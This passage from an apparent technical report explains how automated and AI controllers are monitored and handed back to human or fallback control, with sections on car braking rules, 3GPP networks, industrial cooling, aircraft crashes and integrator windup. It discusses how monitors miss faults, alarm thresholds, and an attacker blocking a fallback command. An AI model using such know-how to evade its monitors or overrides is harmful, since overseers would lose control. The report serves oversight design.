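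NHTSA also considered two alternatives to the tests. One would have required carmakers to document what they did during development to prevent false braking. Volkswagen supported this, but the Alliance argued that it would add paperwork without improving safety. The other would have required cars to store data whenever AEB reduced their speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB supported storing data, but Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA adopted neither alternative, although stored data would have helped far more with diagnosis than the steel-plate test, because it would have come from the places where cars actually brake wrongly.

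### When the warning lamp has to come on

The standard requires a warning lamp, or telltale, to light when a car detects a malfunction in its AEB or when the AEB reduces its own performance below the required level. For example, the lamp must light if snow covers a sensor and makes the system shut down. It need not light when a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance, as long as the system hasn't adjusted itself. It must also light when the car deactivates AEB for a snowplough. NHTSA let carmakers design the symbol, although suppliers had asked for a common one.

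IIHS told NHTSA about a car with a misaligned radar after a crash and another with a crooked camera after a windscreen replacement, neither of which warned its driver. The standard may not change this, because the duty to warn depends on what the car detects. Carmakers complained that the term "malfunction" was too vague and asked for a definition and a test. NHTSA answered that carmakers know best what counts as a malfunction in their own designs, and that a system doesn't have to detect every condition that could impair it. In a typical compliance test, technicians would create an obvious failure, such as by disconnecting the power, so a car that can't recognise a crooked camera could easily pass.

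Toyota raised the related problem that a car may brake unnecessarily if it detects that a sensor has moved but has to keep AEB running. NHTSA confirmed that the car may then reduce or deactivate AEB, provided it turns on the lamp. This seems right, because the driver loses some protection but knows about it and can take the car to a workshop.

### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until 1 September 2031 to comply with FMVSS 127, two years later than the current deadline. Small manufacturers and companies that modify new vehicles would have until September 2032. The proposal also includes a procedure for checking that automatic emergency braking can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. The regulator would learn more from a test with a camera turned by two degrees than from one with a disconnected cable.

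The delay reverses NHTSA's earlier optimism. The standard requires cars to avoid touching a dummy vehicle or pedestrian in every test run, at speeds of up to 100 km/h when the dummy is a vehicle. In 2024, the Alliance argued that this was impracticable because only one car in NHTSA's research had come close, and it still failed some runs at the hardest setting. NHTSA pointed to rapid progress in IIHS tests, where the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h in every run had risen from 10 to 56 percent within one model year. Two years later, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that cars still had difficulty at high speed and in low light, and NHTSA's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

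Carmakers also argued that a rule against any contact would cause more false braking, because the car would have to decide to brake earlier. The physics supports part of this. With the braking the Alliance assumed, a car travelling at 40 km/h has to start braking about 0.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, and one travelling at 80 km/h about 1.4 seconds before. A driver can swerve two metres sideways in roughly 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 80 km/h, the car may therefore brake while an attentive driver is still planning to steer around the obstacle, and it has to predict further ahead.

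In 2024, NHTSA found no evidence that the rule would noticeably increase false braking, or that allowing contact at up to 10 km/h would prevent such an increase. In its new proposal, the agency asks the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Comparable counts of false braking in cars already on the road would settle much of this argument, and the carmakers have those counts.

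In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026), the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary, noting that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB) and that the industry originally had more than five years to comply. Chase also found it odd that the government is giving carmakers more time for AEB while speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. This comparison is weaker than it looks because driverless taxis carry many more sensors than ordinary family cars.

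NHTSA's figure of 362 lives saved a year applies once all cars on the road meet the standard. Two years of new cars that don't meet it would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths over the time those cars are in use. The real number is probably lower because carmakers will keep improving AEB in the meantime. Without the extra two years, rushed and oversensitive software would cause crashes, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. The case for the extra time therefore rests mainly on the test results rather than a comparison of harms.

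### Cars without a driver

A driverless car may have nobody on board who can press a brake pedal. The US brake standard, FMVSS 135, still requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping both requirements for vehicles that no human will ever drive. The proposal, which the agency announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, would keep the limits on stopping distance and would still require pedals in automated cars that have manual controls.

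Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* calls the change meaningful but incremental. The new test would check whether the car stops when its computer commands it to, but not whether the computer gives the command at the right moment. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for that. Until they exist, the agency relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls, which it can use only after a problem emerges.

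The brake standard would require the car to carry the system that commands its brakes, which makes sense because a car that loses its radio connection still has to stop. Remote staff could also have a way to stop the car. They can help a car that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed, for example by suggesting a route around an obstruction, but they are a poor replacement for a driver's override. If a car brakes needlessly for two seconds, a remote worker watching several cars will probably not learn of it until the braking is over.

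Passengers may get a button that tells the car to stop. AAMVA (2026), the association of US and Canadian officials who run driver licensing and vehicle registration, quotes NHTSA as "taking no position at this time" on how such a control should work or how the car should respond. The car's response can determine whether it hits someone. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a passenger takes to react. It then needs another 12 metres to stop if the button triggers hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, or another 48 if it triggers a comfortable stop at 2 metres per second squared. If the software has missed a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, only the hard braking stops the car in time.

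A stop button is also useless against false braking. A driver can override it by pressing the accelerator, but a passenger in a driverless car has no way to tell the car to keep going. This may be sensible, since passengers often aren't watching the road. But because nobody can override false braking, the safety of people in the car behind depends entirely on how quickly the company corrects the software.

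AAMVA wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes and postpone the change until the agency has settled how on-board systems and passenger controls will work together. It argues that police officers, firefighters and paramedics have always been able to control a vehicle by hand in an emergency, and that this matters most when the automated system has failed. It also wants remote drivers to hold a suitable licence.

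The objection about passenger controls is strong, because a carmaker could otherwise install a button that stops the car gently when passengers expect an emergency stop. The argument for the pedal is weaker, because a firefighter who finds a driverless car blocking a street usually needs to move it, and can't do that with a brake pedal but no steering wheel. A standard way to immobilise the car, release its parking brake and push it aside would help more. NHTSA (2026) extended the public comment period by 30 days.

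## Switching to a fallback in plants, networks and machines

Plants, phone networks and machines can often keep a second controller ready to replace the AI, whereas a car that brakes at a shadow has to fall back on its driver, who has about a second to take over. The usual design, called Simplex, is a form of runtime assurance. It combines an AI controller that performs well but can't be proven safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a switch operated by a person or a runtime monitor.

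The trusted controller doesn't have to perform as well as the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. In a cooling plant, the fallback may use more electricity as long as the rooms stay cool. Engineers have to prove only that the fallback and the switch are safe, and they can replace the AI without redoing the proof. The design also works when the main controller is human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground.

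### Recovery, handover and return

A fallback can only help if it takes over early enough. Suppose an AI controls the flow into a tank. With the valve fully open, the level rises 2 centimetres a second, and the fallback needs 10 seconds to close the valve at a steady rate. The level rises 10 centimetres while the valve closes. If the switch to the fallback takes 2 seconds, that adds 4 centimetres, so even a fallback that works perfectly can't prevent an overflow unless the trouble shows up while the level is at least 14 centimetres below the rim.

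A fallback's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to recover. If engineers overestimate this region, the system switches to the fallback too late, and if they underestimate it, the system switches too early and loses much of the AI's benefit. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the region more exactly for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The region depends on how sharply the path bends, so they calculated a separate region for each range of bends in advance. While driving, the robot uses only the regions for the bends just ahead.

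Before each AI command takes effect, the robot's switch predicts where the command would lead and checks whether at least one of several fallback controllers could still recover from there. If none could, the fallback that passed the previous check takes over. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. But the proof holds only for the equations behind it, which leave out some of the robot's real behaviour. The researchers therefore used a more realistic simulation to find how far ahead the switch had to predict, then tested the result on the physical robot.

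Switching to the fallback can itself cause harm. If the AI has a valve 80 percent open and the fallback would set it to 30 percent, an instant change may send a pressure surge through the pipes. Moving the valve gradually avoids the surge but uses up some of the time left for recovery. The fallback also has to start from the valve's actual position, because some controllers build up a false correction while another controller is operating the valve (integrator windup).

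Blending the two controllers is smoother than switching. The command is then

**command = (1 − σ) × AI's command + σ × fallback's command**

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the system nears a limit. Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel each other. If the AI steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mix goes straight into it. Another alternative, the safety filter, changes each unsafe AI command as little as possible. Near a limit, the filter can turn on and off rapidly, which makes the control jerky and wears out the actuators.

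A Simplex switch can also flip back and forth if the AI regains control as soon as the alarm ends. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a stricter limit for returning control to the AI than for taking it away. In the tank, the fallback might take over when the level is 14 centimetres below the rim and return control only when it has dropped to 40 centimetres below. The delivery robot returns to AI control only once it is well inside a smaller region around its path.

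This rule confirms that the tank is safe again without checking whether the AI is. If the original fault is still there, the AI will fill the tank to the limit again. A plant can test for this by letting the AI calculate commands without carrying them out, and comparing them with the fallback's. After a real fault, a person should probably approve the return to AI control.

### How many alarms should trigger a switch

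Suppose a monitor checks the AI once a second and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of checks, independently of earlier alarms. If every alarm triggers a switch to the fallback and the AI regains control at the next check, there will be about 864 false switches in a day's 86,400 checks. If the fallback instead keeps control for ten minutes each time, the AI will run for an average of 100 seconds between false alarms and be in charge only a seventh of the time.

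Requiring three alarms in a row makes false switches much rarer but delays switching by two seconds. The chance that three given checks all raise false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a false switch happens about once in twelve days.

But alarms are rarely independent. Steam in front of a camera or electrical noise on a cable can disturb many checks in a row. Suppose false alarms still make up 1 percent of checks, but each has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. They then come in bursts, and a quarter of the bursts last at least three checks.

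| Alarms needed in a row | False switches if alarms are independent | False switches if alarms come in bursts | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 864 a day | 432 a day | None |
| 2 | About 9 a day | 216 a day | 1 second |
| 3 | One in 12 days | 108 a day | 2 seconds |
| 14 | Practically never | One in 19 days | 13 seconds |

When false alarms come in bursts, the three-alarm rule causes more than a thousand times as many false switches as the simple calculation predicts. Achieving the predicted rate would require about 14 alarms in a row, which takes 13 seconds, and the tank's level can rise by 26 centimetres in that time. Engineers should therefore measure how long false alarms last in the actual plant before choosing how many alarms to require, though it may be better to remove the steam.

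The delay can also be longer than the table shows, because monitors fail to flag some checks during a real fault. A monitor that flags 90 percent of checks during a fault needs 3.7 checks on average to produce three alarms in a row, and one that flags half needs 14.

One way to reduce this problem is to vary the delay before switching by type of alarm. A level sensor reading above its hard limit can trigger the switch at once, while a statistical sign that the input looks unusual can wait for confirmation. Waiting doesn't help if a monitor is stuck and raises the alarm continuously, but switching is still reasonable in that case, because there is no good reason to leave the AI in charge without a working monitor.

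### The mobile-phone network

3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, has written this kind of switch into its specifications. Its Release 19 is the first set of 5G standards with binding rules for AI in the radio link between phone and base station. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3GPP completed the core work in 2025 and that work on Release 20 is due to continue through 2027.

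3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) lists three uses of AI: choosing beams, predicting the state of the radio channel and locating the phone. Conventionally, a phone measures many of the base station's narrow beams to find a good one. With AI, it can measure fewer, and a model predicts the rest. Phones also report the state of the channel, but a report can be out of date by the time the base station uses it. Phones typically send these reports every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.2 to 4.8 metres in that time. A model can predict what the channel will be like when the base station uses the report.

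The fallback is the conventional method, and the base station mostly controls the switch, with no involvement from the phone's owner. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the current general description of the 5G radio network, sets out the procedure for choosing beams. If the model runs in the phone, the phone reports to the base station which AI functions it can use under current conditions. The base station starts performance monitoring and decides how to respond to the results. If the base station runs the model, it also calculates the performance, and 3GPP specifies that it doesn't inform the phone of its decisions.

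When a phone detects that an active AI function no longer applies, it reports this but does not switch the function off. The base station "should deactivate or release" it. Leaving this step to the base station probably helps keep the two ends consistent, but the phone, which detects the problem first, has to wait for the base station to act.

The monitoring works by comparing predictions with measurements. For beams, one score is the percentage of recent checks in which the best measured beam was among the few that the model ranked highest. The base station can fall back when this score drops below a chosen limit. But the checks require measurements that the AI was supposed to make unnecessary, so an operator who wants faster detection has to measure more and loses some of the benefit.

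A monitor that looks only for a falling score can also miss a model that no longer suits its surroundings. Huang and colleagues simulated moving a model that compresses channel reports from one kind of urban radio environment to another. The model's score could rise after the move because the new environment was simpler, but switching to a model trained for that environment improved the score by about another 10 percent.

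The standards set no time limit for a correction to take effect. Kumar (2026) studied why this matters in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, using a simplified simulation of a network whose conditions change just as a new AI controller takes over. Kumar ran 150 controllers 20 times each and measured how far and for how long service fell below the required level.

| Response to a poor controller | No extra delay | 5 steps' delay | 40 steps' delay |
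|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new controller | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Return to the old one when performance falls below a limit | 20.5 | 46.3 | Not stated |
| Blend the two and back off when the system becomes unstable | 7.6 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

Five steps of delay removed about 97 percent of the benefit of switching back. Blending did better, which seems to contradict the warnings about it, but Kumar measured average service and did not try to prove safety. The steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, so the results can't be used to set a time limit for real networks, but they do show that delay can leave a network with almost no benefit from a good fallback.

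Kumar proposes that every device be able to switch itself to a conventional mode after a timeout or a detected failure, since it may need the fallback when communication has broken down. This seems right, and it goes further than the present rule for phones. Switching alone becomes more complicated in Release 20, where a model in the phone compresses the channel report and a matching model in the base station decompresses it. If only one end changes its model, the other may misread the data. Kumar therefore wants the pair to change together or enter a known recovery state.

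The risk of attack is another reason for a local fallback. An attacker who blocks a genuine command to return to the conventional method can keep a bad model running, while forging such a command only takes away the AI's benefit.

### Cooling plants and a gas plant

A fallback design suits industrial cooling because temperatures change slowly and a conventional controller usually exists already. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it collected data from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many possible actions and chose one that met its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the action against separate limits before carrying it out.

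Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and control passed smoothly to the site's ordinary rules. The system also switched to those rules automatically if the AI violated a safety limit, and it discarded low-confidence actions. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency compared with the period before AI control rose from 12 to around 30 percent. These are the company's own figures, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators left AI mode or the automatic switch intervened. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier Google figure of 40 percent, for a system that only made recommendations, drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who more recently reported savings of 14 to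 21 percent at another production data centre.

Two commercial sites provide better evidence. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent from AI that DeepMind and Google developed and tested with Trane, a building controls company. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results come from live comparisons with the existing controller, one on a university campus and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. If the AI found no action that was safe according to its cautious predictions, the existing controller took over. The survey notes that these were two field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread installation.

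An operator who doubts the AI can easily afford to switch it off for a day. If conventional cooling costs €10,000 a day, doing so gives up about €900 to €1,300 in savings.

AI also controls processes in plants that handle dangerous materials. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents from the automation company Yokogawa control the removal of acid gas. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), Yokogawa trained and tested the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In initial results, the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, fell by 10 to 15 percent. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* adds that power use fell by around 5 percent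 and that operators intervened by hand much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies advises plants to prepare the fallback before they need it. A plant should have the vendor let operators disable AI features, and should make sure that every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. It should also set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. Its safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

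The guidance leaves the thresholds to each plant. For instance, a waterworks might decide to stop using an AI demand forecast once it has been more than 10 percent wrong for an hour, which staff can check without understanding the model. CISA also wants operators to know how many false alarms to expect compared with real ones, which they need to know to choose a trigger.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Google moved to automatic control after operators found it too much work to carry out its earlier system's recommendations and asked for the change. Both positions are reasonable. Approving every action keeps operators in practice, but they may stop checking if they have to approve hundreds of harmless changes. For slow processes such as cooling, strict limits and an easy way to leave AI control may be a better use of their attention.

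All of this advice is voluntary, and a small plant may lack the bargaining power to get an off switch from its vendor.

### Who may correct a machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as it stood in May 2026, requires machine makers to keep self-evolving machines within a defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct these machines "at all times" to keep them safe, but neither the machines nor their operators may make hazardous changes to settings or rules.

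A manufacturer can let operators adjust a safety setting without letting them make it hazardous. Suppose a robot arm stops when its model detects a person within 2 metres, but it also keeps stopping for a swinging cable, so the operator wants to reduce the distance to 1 metre. If the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 1.28 metres before it stops. A setting of 1 metre would be hazardous, while 1.5 metres would leave 22 centimetres to spare. The manufacturer can therefore let the operator choose any distance from 1.5 metres upwards and block shorter ones.

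That removes most of the conflict, because the duty to allow correction concerns safety, not convenience. The conflict is harder to resolve when the correction is urgent. If the model stops recognising people in a new kind of work jacket, the operator knows about the danger but can't retrain the model, and the manufacturer may need weeks. The provision doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction, or how soon after a fault is discovered. In practice, the operator can stop the arm or run it in a mode that doesn't rely on the model, such as at low speed behind a fence.

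The regulation supports this kind of fallback. If a machine has modes that need different protective measures, it must have a selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. The selected mode overrides all others, and only the emergency stop can override it. If a mode disables a guard, dangerous functions may work only under reduced risk and while the operator holds a control, unless other measures make the work area safe.

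Where relevant, makers must also adapt self-evolving machines to communicate what they are going to do and why. A light could show which way a robot arm will move next, but explaining why is much harder for a model that outputs only a number.

### Remote supervision and emergency stops

A remote supervisor is a weak safeguard against sudden danger. Suppose an autonomous warehouse vehicle moves at 2 metres per second, the video arrives half a second late and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react. The vehicle travels 4 metres before it begins to brake. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires autonomous mobile machines to perform their safety functions themselves.

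The regulation allows the remote supervisor only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervision function is inactive, so a network failure can stop a whole fleet. That may be safe in a warehouse, but it is a problem if the machines stop in front of the exits.

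Emergency stops also have limits. The EU's machinery regulation treats them as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute. If a press closes in 0.3 seconds, for example, nobody can reach the button in time. The regulation exempts machines where a stop would not reduce the risk, as well as portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. Releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. The EU's AI Act has a separate stop requirement for high-risk systems.

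Stopping everything can also be dangerous. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat needs its cooling pump most when something has gone wrong. The regulation therefore requires the emergency stop to end the hazardous process quickly "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. In the reactor, the stop might shut off the supply of chemicals but leave the pump running.

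### When the fallback fails

A fallback that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby controller fails once in ten years on average. If the plant tests it every month and repairs any fault at once, the controller will be out of order about 0.4 percent of the time. With yearly tests, this rises to 5 percent, and without tests, the controller has a 63 percent chance of failing within ten years. An occasional false switch therefore has the benefit of testing the fallback. A plant that has eliminated nearly all false switches needs to schedule tests instead.

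CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The guidance doesn't measure this loss, so a plant can't use it to work out how quickly skills fade or how much practice is enough. But the mechanism is plausible. For example, if ten operators together intervene 20 times a week and AI reduces this to twice a week, each operator goes from two interventions a week to one every five weeks on average, and those that remain may be the difficult cases. The drop in manual intervention at Fadhili is good for efficiency, but it also gives operators less practice.

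CISA recommends clear procedures and training in checking the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what the operators can see and hear. Regular operation without the AI would also help, and one hour a week on the fallback gives up only about 0.6 percent of the AI's savings. Operators shouldn't practise dangerous situations on a live plant, but a simulator built to train the AI could also train the operators.

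A well-maintained fallback can still be unsafe if the plant, or the way the AI runs it, has changed. Google's AI surprised operators by learning to produce colder water than normal in winter. The ordinary rules may cope with such a state, but engineers have to check, because the fallback's designers may never have considered it. Engineers should repeat the check whenever they replace a pump or let the AI use a wider operating range. They also have to make sure that the fallback doesn't depend on the same faulty sensor as the AI, or it will act on the same wrong information.

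A company can run only so many sites by hand at once, and tests that cover one site at a time can easily miss this limit. Two operators may be able to run one pumping station by hand, but not twenty. If all twenty use the same model and a bad update makes it fail everywhere, the company will have nobody to operate most of the stations, even though each has a working fallback.

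## When automatic control works against an override

Taking over by hand works only if the automatic control yields to the person. Some controllers keep acting against the person, and others build up a correction and apply it when they get control back. A controller can do either by following a short formula, without having the kind of goal that Soares and colleagues' conditions for agents address.

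### How a controller cancels a person's action

A feedback controller measures a quantity, such as a temperature, and subtracts it from a target. It then acts to shrink the difference, called the error. Many controllers calculate their output from two terms:

**output = K × error + k × (error added up over time)**

The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains.

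Suppose a controller holds a room at 21 degrees, and someone who feels too warm opens a window. If the heating stayed the same, the room would cool by 3 degrees. But the controller's formula doesn't include the reason the temperature fell, so the controller treats the open window as a disturbance, like a cold night, and raises the heating. Suppose it has only a proportional term, which adds 10 percentage points of heating per degree of error, and each point warms the room by 0.2 degrees. The room then ends up 1 degree cooler instead of 3. With an integral term added, the heating rises by 15 points and the room returns to 21 degrees with the window still open, unless the heater reaches full power first.

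Trained models often provide input to automatic controllers. In a lane-keeping car, a model may estimate where the lane is while an ordinary controller steers towards its centre. If the model mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and the driver resists the resulting steering, the controller calculates a growing error and may steer harder.

### A correction stored during manual control

Opening a window leaves the controller in charge of the heating. An operator who switches a valve to manual disconnects the controller from it, but the controller may go on calculating. Suppose a steam valve is 40 percent open when the operator takes over, and the operator holds it there for 30 minutes while the temperature stays 2 degrees below target. The integral adds 0.5 percentage points of valve opening per degree-minute (an error of one degree lasting one minute), so it stores

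**0.5 × 2 × 30 = 30 percentage points**

When the operator hands control back, the valve jumps from 40 to 70 percent because of the correction the controller accumulated during the override. Only an error in the opposite direction can remove that correction, which takes 20 minutes if the process then runs 3 degrees too hot.

This is integrator windup, which can also affect a standby fallback controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, calls it the most frequently documented problem with integral action in buildings. The preferred remedy there is to disable the controller whenever the plant is off.

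*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) covers other simple remedies, including resetting the integral, freezing it, and clipping it at a limit, typically 50 to 80 percent of what the actuator can deliver. Clipping may do little in the valve example. If the integral supplies the whole valve opening, it reaches only 70 percent, so a limit of 80 percent has no effect.

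A more precise method, back-calculation, makes the controller track the manual value. It adds a term to the integral:

**change in integral per minute = k × error + (actual valve position − calculated position) / T**

The new term corrects the calculated valve position more strongly the further it drifts from the real one. With a tracking time *T* of 2 minutes, the gap in the example settles at 2 percentage points, so the valve moves by 2 points at handback instead of 30. In the review's example of a valve after a restart, back-calculation and disabling the controller gave almost identical smooth recoveries, while a controller with neither overshot for a long time.

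Tracking requires the valve's actual position. A controller that checks only whether the valve has reached its limit won't detect a problem when the valve is at 40 percent, and a controller without a position sensor can't detect that somebody has turned the valve by hand.

Tracking also doesn't correct the problem that led the operator to take over. If the temperature sensor reads 2 degrees too low, then after handback the controller will open the valve by 1 percentage point per minute, to about 70 percent after half an hour. The operator has to correct the sensor or the target before handing back control.

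### China Airlines 140

Two aircraft types show how dangerous such conflicts can become. Neither system used machine learning. Both followed rules that engineers had written.

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan with the first officer flying by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered the lever for go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. Thirteen seconds later, with that mode still on, one of the pilots engaged the autopilots. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to descend.

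The A300 raises or lowers its nose with its elevators and with the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger moving surface that has the elevators hinged to its back edge. Pushing the wheel disconnected the autopilot from the elevators but not from the stabiliser. The elevators went nose-down while the autopilot moved the stabiliser nose-up, from 5.3 degrees to its limit of 12.3. The cockpit recorder picked up three presses of the switch that lets pilots move the stabiliser, but this switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

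The first officer disconnected the autopilots after 31 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed at its limit. Automatic stall protection then increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to climb away, but the nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It crashed about 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists 264 deaths among the 271 people on board.

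The pilots made mistakes that the design made hard to recognise. Airbus had planned a warning sound for any lengthy stabiliser movement. The British regulator asked for fewer of these warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed them altogether whenever an autopilot was in command. The manual also described overriding the autopilot as a protection against abnormal behaviour but prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally, without explaining how pilots should tell normal from abnormal behaviour.

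After three earlier incidents, Airbus had issued a modification in June 1993 that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus labelled the modification "Recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the conflict.

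After the accident, the French regulator made the modification compulsory. It gives the crew authority over the whole aircraft through the control they are already using, though only above 400 feet. Below that height, a pilot could still create the same conflict. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission therefore recommended three further changes:

- a disconnect by force on the control column that works at any altitude and in any phase of flight
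- a function that prevents a long override from driving the stabiliser against the elevators
- a direct warning of prolonged stabiliser movement, whether or not an autopilot is on

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 1994 Nagoya crash, the autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up while the pilots were pushing the controls forward to lower the nose. On the 737 MAX, an automatic trim function called MCAS stopped when the pilots countered it, then started again.

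The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) operated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, became too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. This made the control column feel heavier to pull, as US rules require. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor that the automatic trim system MCAS was using read about 21 degrees higher than the other. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, includes a log of what followed. MCAS moved the nose down, and the captain pressed a switch on the control wheel to trim it up again. Pressing the switch stopped MCAS but also reset it, so it could act again five seconds after the captain let go. This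 happened 21 times in a little over five minutes.

The captain kept the stabiliser near a safe position, then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the trim switch too briefly to undo each MCAS activation. Over the next 47 seconds, the trim indicator fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to the nose-down limit. Each activation started from the stabiliser's current position, so every incomplete correction left it further nose-down. With the flaps up, MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switch did. Eventually, even pulling the control column with more than 45 kilograms of force could not counter the nose-down trim, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

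On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling. Pilots could still stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but the manuals did not mention MCAS. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight used the switches after about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, and landed safely.

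The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded from that previous flight that an average crew could handle the fault, although the next crew had not. It ordered revised instructions for pilots. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed four months later, killing all 157 people on board. Evidence linking the two accidents led the agency to ground the aircraft (FAA, 2020). It then required Boeing to ensure that safety after a stabiliser failure would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

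| | Original design | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS uses one | Software compares both and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Repetition | Can act again five seconds after the pilot releases the switch | Acts once per period of high angle of attack |
| Total movement | Each activation adds to the last | Stops while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
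| Faulty computer command | Pilots may have to react in time | A second flight computer detects the command and blocks it |
| Sensor-disagreement alert | Works only with an optional gauge | Always works |

The limit on total movement restores the crew's authority most directly, because it protects them even if MCAS activates wrongly several times. Comparing the sensors makes such activations less likely, but if the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor alone.

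The alert in the last row should have been on every 737 MAX. It appears when the two sensors have differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But in the delivered software it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not. KNKT reports that Boeing discovered this in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have given the pilots, and the mechanics who had worked on the aircraft the day before, a reason to suspect the sensor.

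### Retraining on data that contain overrides

An engineer can find a five-second reset by reading the software. A component that learns can pick up similar behaviour from its training data, where it is much harder to see. This can affect frozen components too, because their makers may train the next version on recordings from devices in use.

Suppose a steering model drifts towards the edge of the road in a certain bend. Drivers correct it on 990 of 1,000 passes, and on the other ten the car leaves its lane. If engineers retrain the model on how each pass ended, it will learn that drifting there takes the car out of its lane 1 percent of the time, when without a driver it would happen every time. The retrained model will then rely on drivers' corrections without accounting for them. To avoid this, engineers should count each correction as a failure by the model and use the driver's steering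 as the right answer.

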